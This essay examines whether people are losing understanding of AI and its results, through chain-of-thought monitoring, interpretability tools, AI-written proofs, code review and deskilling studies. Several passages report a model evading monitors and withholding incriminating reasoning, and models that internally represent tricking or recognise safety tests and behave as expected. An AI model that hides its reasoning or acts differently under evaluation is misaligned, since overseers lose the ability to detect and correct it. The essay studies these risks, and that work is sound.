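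The AI's lead over the participants was also small, at 0.482 to 0.466. A better model would detect more of the missing deliveries on its own, and we can't tell from Baek and colleagues' results how much the same people would then add.

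## Are AI systems and their results becoming harder for people to understand?

The people who improved on a language model in the stock-control experiment could read its reasons and see how their orders turned out. With more capable AI, the reasons may be harder to follow and the results may be too numerous or difficult to check. In a June 2026 *Science* article, *A narrowing window to understand AI*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued that people's understanding of AI in general is shrinking. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, and that they think even partial understanding is useful if it reveals risks early. Their article doesn't ask anyone to understand every parameter of a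 model.

Horvitz and West start from AI that designs and refines other AI. Each new system may perform better than the last while people find it harder to explain why, a condition known as operational opacity. Developers already use AI to build AI, but the decline in understanding is a forecast, and developers could influence it. Horvitz and West want systems that contribute to their own development to generate explanations that people can examine.

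Some people also worry that AI agents communicating with one another may drift away from language humans can follow. The evidence for this is thin. Carter's 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem* mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and some stopped using English. But Carter thinks the site has more to do with "AI slop" than with science.

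Finally, agents that work with the same person for a long time may learn her habits, motives and fears, while she understands them less and less. Chess engines that predict people's moves and thinking times show that AI can model people in a narrow field, but not that agents will model a person's fears equally well. An AI's growing knowledge of its user also wouldn't by itself reduce what she knows about the AI. Horvitz and West add that people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". This is only a possibility, but it is consistent with the previous section's calculation, in which a user gains less from learning an AI's errors as the errors become rarer.

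People can try to understand an AI system, meaning how it reaches its output and what it will do next, or its results, such as a proof or a program. These two kinds of understanding can change independently. For example, a mathematician might fully understand a proof from a model whose workings nobody can explain.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. A language model usually does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so writing down intermediate results and reading them back helps it with long problems, much as it helps a person do long division. These notes contain part of the model's reasoning, and a person can read them or have another AI search them for signs of trouble.

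A model's chain of thought shows only part of its reasoning, because the model can work out some things without writing them down and may leave out whatever decided the answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model at the time, states that monitors can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

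OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide something, and that it found no sign of a secret code in ordinary-looking text. Astra also behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging relied partly on written reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, a model that revealed less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

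Future models may reveal even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work between written words. Several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they predicted that other companies would choose to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

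### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's computations directly, so they don't depend on what it writes. Their tools have been improving. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them.

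A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every position in the text, and it turns the list at the last layer into a score for each possible next word. The lens estimates how a small change to h at an intermediate layer would affect the last layer, at that position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many positions in a thousand sample texts, which removes whatever is specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to put that internal state into words. Multiplying J by a particular h and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

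When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the request or the answer. In a model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out bad behaviour the model had not shown before. This supports another of Horvitz and West's concerns, that models may recognise a test and respond as the evaluators expect.

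The model also seems to use the representations that these words reflect. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning.

However, a list of words is far from an explanation. "Trick" might alert an engineer to a problem without telling her who is being tricked or how. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word), its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it misses most of what the model represents. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which suggests the technique isn't specific to Claude but doesn't confirm the safety findings.

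Interpretability could make up for some of what people lose when written reasoning becomes less informative, but we can't yet say how much. Gurnee and colleagues' main examples come from a model that was just over nine months old when they published. The lens requires access to a model's internal numbers, so only OpenAI could apply it to Astra.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing results faster than people can understand them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

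Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In a Lean proof, a human or AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It rejects a proof with a gap, even one that looks plausible to a reader.

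Lean checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the theorem people care about. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The proof is then easy, since 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on. Lean would accept it, because the statement in the code is true. A person therefore has to check that the definitions mean what they should and that the programmer hasn't added an axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article about an earlier OpenAI release, raises the same difficulty.

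Even when the formal statement is perfect, a proof certificate doesn't show which of its thousands of steps contains the main idea, why the approach works where others failed, or whether it would work on another problem. Mathematicians usually want to learn these things from a proof at least as much as they want certainty.

A case from September 2026 shows how wide the gap between certainty and explanation can be. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who worked through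 the paper could therefore gain a good understanding of an argument that Lean never checked.

Physicists accepted another result without claiming to fully understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem, and on November 10 they declared themselves satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If people only need to know that the theorem is true, this is a strong example for the view that proven reliability can replace understanding.

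### What mathematicians have confirmed

Independent mathematicians have so far confirmed very little about the 722 manuscripts by reading them. By mid-November, no one seems to have reported reading one of the proofs from start to finish and confirming it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

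The best-known result in the collection is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that almost no one had yet understood any of the proofs in the collection. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told him that it read like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics", with much that was unclear and many unexplained references to earlier work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic recalls a senior colleague saying of another of the papers that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

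These are first impressions, some from the first night. Human proofs can also take months or years to absorb, and bad writing is a different problem from ideas that no human could follow. An earlier result gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, and experts soon traced the main step of one proof to ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Scientific American quotes Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, calling the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

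People may have understood the August proof sooner partly because OpenAI's staff helped write it up. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model produced the arguments and staff helped prepare the manuscripts. They could hardly give 722 manuscripts the same attention. In October the company supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it plans to pay for workshops where people can study the major results. If those workshops succeed, the October proofs will turn out to have been badly explained for lack of time and editing. If experts still can't say why the proofs work after a year of trying, the case for a real limit on human understanding will be much stronger.

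### Code that nobody comments on

Software companies face the same shortage of readers every day. A programmer submits a finished change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is "merged" into the product. Reviewers look for defects, and in doing so they learn what their colleagues have built.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

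AI reviewers took up much of the difference. The share of pull requests with an automated review went from about 19% to 84%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these percentages by the growth in volume gives a rough picture of how much code people read:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
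| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold, so whether human scrutiny rose or fell depends on which of the two is counted.

The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence that the company could rely on code that fewer people had read, since developers should have had to reverse more of it if it had been dramatically worse.

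However, neither the merge rate nor the reversal rate measures what reviewers understood. A merge means only that a person or program accepted the change. If reviewers approved everything without reading it, every pull request would merge. To reverse a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it, so people who understand their code poorly may reverse fewer changes. He et al. caution that both rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

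Comments are an imperfect measure too. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, or comment on a variable name and miss the logic. Reviewers also don't seem to let AI-written code through more easily than other code, so the problem seems to be the volume of code more than careless review. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-authored ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

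The author's understanding of the code may have changed more than the reviewer's. A developer who writes a change herself has to work out what it does, so even unreviewed code used to have one person who understood it. With AI-written code, a reviewer may be the first person to think it through, and about a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer. He and colleagues didn't test what either authors or reviewers knew about the code. They also studied a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other firms may not have changed as much.

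### Carter's legibility problem

Carter fears the same thing will happen throughout science. He uses "legibility problem" for the risk that AI-produced knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding, and he explicitly distinguishes this from interpretability.

Carter expects trouble for two reasons. The first is that useful discoveries could be lost in more output than any institution can sort through. The second draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions change the concepts scientists think with, as when germ theory changed what counted as the cause of a disease. Scientists have usually had a generation to adjust to such changes, but Carter thinks AI could bring them every few years or months. He also thinks AI systems have no particular reason to express what they find in human concepts.

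The October manuscripts show that volume is already a problem, at least in mathematics. The evidence for alien concepts is weaker, because at least some of the AI proofs, though they may be hard to read, seem to use mathematics that people already had. According to the physicist Edward Witten, the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. People were also making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture by themselves, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of their own.

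Carter goes too far when he concludes that discoveries people can't interpret can't be deployed. He gives a counterexample himself, the diabetes drug metformin, which doctors have prescribed for about 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. They can prescribe it because trials have shown what it does to patients. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, but a new drug from an AI could go through the same kind of trials. Someone would need to understand the trials and their results, but not most of the theory that led to the drug.

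Carter's argument is more convincing for discoveries that no trial can test in this way, such as a new theory meant to guide further research. Scientists who can't follow the theory won't know which experiment to do next unless they ask the AI. To address this without slowing AI down, he proposes a "translation layer", which would include AI systems built to explain findings rather than make them.

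### Falling, or falling behind?

The claim that people understand AI less and less can mean either that their knowledge is shrinking or that it is growing more slowly than AI's capabilities. Chess is an example of the second. Top engines now play in ways that even grandmasters can't fully explain, yet Carter notes that today's grandmasters, who study with engines, are stronger than any earlier generation.

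Most of the evidence fits this second pattern. Mathematicians know as much as they did before October 2026, but there are now many more theorems that a computer has checked and nobody can explain. At He and colleagues' company, people commented on more code than before but on a smaller share of it. Interpretability researchers can see things inside models that they couldn't see a few years ago. Written reasoning is the exception, because OpenAI's tests found an actual decline from one model to the next. That is a single comparison by one company, and written reasoning is one of several ways to learn about a model.

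Falling behind can still be dangerous when people need to control a system, because the share they understand then matters more than the total. Someone who only wants to learn mathematics isn't harmed by the theorems she hasn't read. But if an engineer is responsible for keeping a service running, a change that nobody read can bring it down, however many other changes she has read.

Researchers could tell the two patterns apart by giving experts a fixed amount of time with each new model, along with any written reasoning and interpretability tools available, and then asking them to predict what it will do in cases they haven't seen. One set of tasks should stay the same for every model, and another should come from the hardest work each model can do. Suppose the experts' accuracy rises from 70% to 75% on the unchanging tasks between two models but drops from 60% to 45% on the hardest ones.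 Understanding would then be growing but falling behind capability. If accuracy on the unchanging tasks instead dropped to 55%, people would understand the new model less well even at work the old one could do. The experts would need to be equally skilled each time. The cases would also need to be ones where experts can't score well by always predicting success, because otherwise a better model would look easier to understand just because it made fewer errors.

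Software companies could run a cheaper test by asking developers, a month after a change merges, what it does and what would break without it. In mathematics, researchers could measure how long people take to understand a proof. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, OpenAI's models produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and that a Lean version existed a day later. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are now examining the result with a colleague. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify it. The measurement would end when someone who didn't produce the proof can explain it to other experts and answer their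 questions without consulting the manuscript.

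## Does relying on AI weaken people's own understanding?

People may fail to follow an AI's work because there is too much of it, because it is hard, or because they have stopped doing that kind of work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this last problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants where a control system runs the process and a person watches it. If something goes wrong, the operator has to take over, and needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what failed. Experienced operators could bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while beginners overshot and swung back and forth around the target. Operators have to keep running the process themselves to maintain these skills, but they get little practice when the control system does it for them.

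Bainbridge concluded that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, quotes this and applies her argument to people who check chatbots' answers. Bainbridge also wrote that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts (reproduced in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). A plausible reason is that people practise on the easy parts.

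Her remark about skills fading concerns physical skills, and understanding may not fade in the same way. AI could also weaken understanding without anyone forgetting anything. A doctor can lose a skill she has used for decades, but a student who lets a chatbot do her algebra may never learn it. Someone who could solve a problem may also give up on it because she is used to instant answers.

### Losing a skill

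The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because of a trial, the system was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

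Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 39 of the 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

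The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. Detection also fell most in the centres where it had been highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

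With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% before the AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In an earlier meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain the Polish figures about as well.

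Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI, which would be a change in effort. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

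### Never acquiring it

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could use written instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

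The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). The AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25. It did finish more of the work, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

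The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding a Trio concept that later came up in the quiz. Error messages also give immediate feedback, which people need to learn where an AI fails, too.

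The experiment was small, and participants took the quiz right after a single session. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio. Someone who needed Trio for work might go back and study it. On the other hand, today's coding agents leave the programmer less to do than a chatbot does, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more.

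A larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes, and others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.

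GPT Base helped students during practice, but once they lost access to it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. A student who would otherwise have got 60 marks out of 100 would get about 50. Bastani and colleagues think the students had used GPT-4, the model behind GPT Base, as a "crutch". The experiment covered one school and a few topics, so it doesn't show whether students would have caught up by the end of the year.

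AI assistance harmed learning in some trials, but in others it helped or had no detectable effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people writing essays. Those people wrote better essays, but the researchers detected no difference in what they learned.

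### No longer trying

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people give up sooner after using AI. They ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

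Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers cost them nothing, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The figures below are for the three final problems, which nobody had AI for:

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
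| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

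The reading experiment did find more skipping, but it had only 168 people after exclusions and a one-question pretest. The evidence that people do worse after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. Skipping also accounts for only part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved roughly 79% of the problems they tried, and the control group solved 83%. Lack of practice may explain the rest, since the control group had just worked through 11 problems by themselves.

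Liu and colleagues propose that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone starts to feel slow and difficult, but they didn't test this explanation. They also tested people only immediately after the AI was removed, when some may have been annoyed at losing it, and they acknowledge that the effect might be gone within hours. More worryingly, it might build up over months of daily use, but sessions of about 15 minutes are too short to tell.

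### The capability–comprehension gap

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) combine these concerns into one argument in *Position*. They describe a "capability–comprehension gap", in which a person's results with AI improve while her own mental model of the task gets worse. This is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its graph of performance rising as understanding falls illustrates the argument and is not based on data.

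Lin and colleagues think the gap between capability and understanding opens because the AI delivers a finished answer. The person no longer has to choose assumptions, try awkward cases or justify trade-offs, so she stops updating her understanding of the task. She checks only whether the answer looks plausible, and stops once it reads well. The AI makes up for what she no longer understands, until something unusual happens and she has to work out what went wrong. They argue that a more accurate AI wouldn't remove this danger, because people would have fewer occasions to notice how much they had forgotten.

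They propose that designers and institutions should preserve a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least that someone in a given role must understand, even with AI to help, to oversee the work meaningfully. Someone below it might still approve every decision, but she couldn't recover from a serious fault. This proposal applies a version of the threshold reading of "understanding matters more" to control.

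Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold. The decline might at least be steep, because small errors compound when a task takes several steps. Suppose an engineer has to get five steps right in a row to trace a fault. If she is right 95% of the time at each step, she succeeds 77% of the time. If her accuracy at each step drops to 80%, she succeeds only 33% of the time. But in this model she never suddenly becomes useless, so setting any minimum would mean deciding how much risk to accept.

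The experiments support parts of this argument. With AI, the Turkish students did better than the students they were compared with, and without it they did worse, but they may have learned less without forgetting anything. The programmers knew nothing about Trio beforehand, so they had no understanding of it to lose. The endoscopists did get worse, but their results with AI were no better than their earlier results without it.

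Liu and colleagues' second experiment may be the closest match to the slow decay that Lin and colleagues describe. Among people who used the AI mainly to get answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the pretest to the final problems, while the control group's results hardly changed. But this drop appeared after about 15 minutes, so it is very different from a slow decay.

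### Ways of working with AI

Whether people keep learning may depend on what they ask the AI to do. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which brand a company should back and to write a memo to its chief executive. The researchers went through nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and found three styles of work:

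| Style | Share of consultants | How they worked | Effect on skill, according to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyborg | 60% | Used AI throughout, in a constant back-and-forth | Learned to use AI and kept their professional expertise |
| Centaur | 14% | Used AI for selected parts and directed the work themselves | Deepened their professional expertise |
| Self-automator | 27% | Handed over the whole job and barely edited the result | Gained neither |

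The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own answer, as good practice would suggest, but it confidently defended a wrong answer and convinced them.

Candelon and colleagues don't describe any test of the consultants' skills before or after the task, so the last column is best treated as a hypothesis. The consultants also chose their own styles, so those who became centaurs may have been better at this sort of problem from the start. Their decision to keep control may have been as much a result of their expertise as a cause of it.

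The experiments that did test people show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin grouped the programmers who had AI by how they used it. The groups that asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with code averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those that had the AI write or debug their code averaged between 24% and 39%. Each group had only two to seven people. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

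Here, too, people chose how to use the AI, which can make comparisons between them misleading, as Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows. Participants who asked mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of these last two groups had relied on AI, so the difference between them must come mostly from who the 37 were, or from chance. The same factors could explain some of the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

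The school experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers decided which version of the AI students got. A third group used GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a similar chatbot with input from teachers, designed to give hints instead of answers. Bastani and colleagues found that these safeguards largely removed the harm to later grades. This result doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input, and avoiding harm is less than teaching better than a textbook.

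Liu and colleagues doubt that such designs will be enough, because the temptation to get a complete answer remains. A student whose school gives her GPT Tutor can still open an ordinary chatbot on her phone.

### Arithmetic by hand

One reply is that most adults now rarely do arithmetic such as long division by hand, and little harm has come of it. If AI will be available anyway, testing what people can do without it may measure something that no longer matters.

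Liu and colleagues answer that people need fractions and reading before they can go on to algebra or critical reasoning. This is a good reason for children to learn such skills before handing them over to a machine, but a much weaker reason for adults to keep practising them. The participants in these experiments came from an online research platform and were not children learning fractions for the first time.

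The comparison with calculators works only for some uses of AI, though. Calculators are so reliable that nobody has to take over mid-sum, so the problem Bainbridge described hardly arises. Their users also still decide which sum to do, and can usually tell if the answer is ten times too big. AI is already like a calculator for some tasks and will probably become so for more. But where it still makes mistakes that users have to catch, those who have let their skills lapse could miss them.

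It also matters how often the AI is available. Take the colonoscopy figures at face value: AI adds 8.1 percentage points to detection when it is on, and doctors who have got used to it lose 6.0 points when it is off. If a clinic uses AI for a share s of its examinations, its overall detection rate changes by

8.1 · s − 6.0 · (1 − s)

The clinic's overall detection rate rises above its original level once it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But if the trials measured the 8.1-point gain against doctors who had already got worse, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, AI-assisted detection is only 2.1 points above the original level, and the threshold rises to 74%. The Polish centres used AI in 53% of examinations, and their combined detection rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%, although the change in workload may account for some of the drop.

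### What a person needs to know to check the work

Some skills matter more than others for judging AI output. For code, Shen and Tamkin pick out debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it, and think that remembering exact syntax will matter less. Lin and colleagues similarly think that a developer can forget syntax as long as she knows what must always be true in the program and how it might fail. They also think that a doctor needn't be able to diagnose patients without AI, but must be able to list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, spot contradictions and know when to escalate a case. Their claim about doctors is harder to defend, because listing those conditions is a large part of diagnosis.

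It is not clear whether people can keep the ability to judge work they no longer do. Two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. They averaged 86%, the highest of any group with AI. Programmers who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it, so writing code by hand may not be what teaches people. But the highest-scoring group had only two people, and the programmers without AI probably learned some of their debugging skill by making their own mistakes.

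The answer may also differ by job. An accountant can check a total by estimating it, and a programmer can run a program on cases where she knows the right result, so neither has to redo the work. But a doctor who wants to catch the growths that an AI missed has to search the bowel as carefully as if the AI were off. She can't safely lose that skill as long as the AI misses growths that matter.

Not everyone in an organisation needs every skill. A software company might manage with a few people who can trace difficult faults, provided they are available when something breaks. However, those people learned by doing the sort of junior work that companies now give to AI, and AI also speeds up less experienced programmers the most. A company could save time on junior tasks for ten years and then have nobody to replace its experts.

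Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent deskilling. Doctors at the Polish centres happened to get such practice, since the AI was off in 47% of the examinations after it was introduced. If the AI did cause the drop in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice might help more if doctors treated unaided examinations as training and learned afterwards what they had missed, but this has not yet been tested in colonoscopy. Mori says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

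## Can people oversee an AI that is more skilled than they are?

Someone who has lost a skill, or never had it, is badly placed to check a machine that has it. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets 75% of them right. A reviewer works out each answer for herself and approves the AI's answer only if it matches her own. If the AI is right with probability a, she is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of approved answers that are right is

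a · q / (a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q))

| Reviewer's own accuracy | AI errors she stops | Right answers she rejects | Approved answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 55% | 55% | 45% | 79% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 96% |

If a reviewer can only guess whether an AI's answers are good, the ones she approves will be no better on average than the rest, and she will reject half of the good ones. People have the most to gain from an AI on tasks they can't do themselves, but their unaided checks are least useful on those tasks.

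### Answers, reasoning and goals

The reviewer can often check an answer without solving the problem herself, contrary to the table's assumption. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person working with a pencil might divide it by each prime number in turn and succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. If an AI tells her that the answer is 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the numbers.

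How easily a person can check the work of a more skilled AI depends on what the AI claims. She can check a claimed pair of factors by multiplying them, but to check that 8,053 has no factors besides 1 and itself, she would have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. Similarly, one failed test proves that a program has a fault, but no single test proves that it has none.

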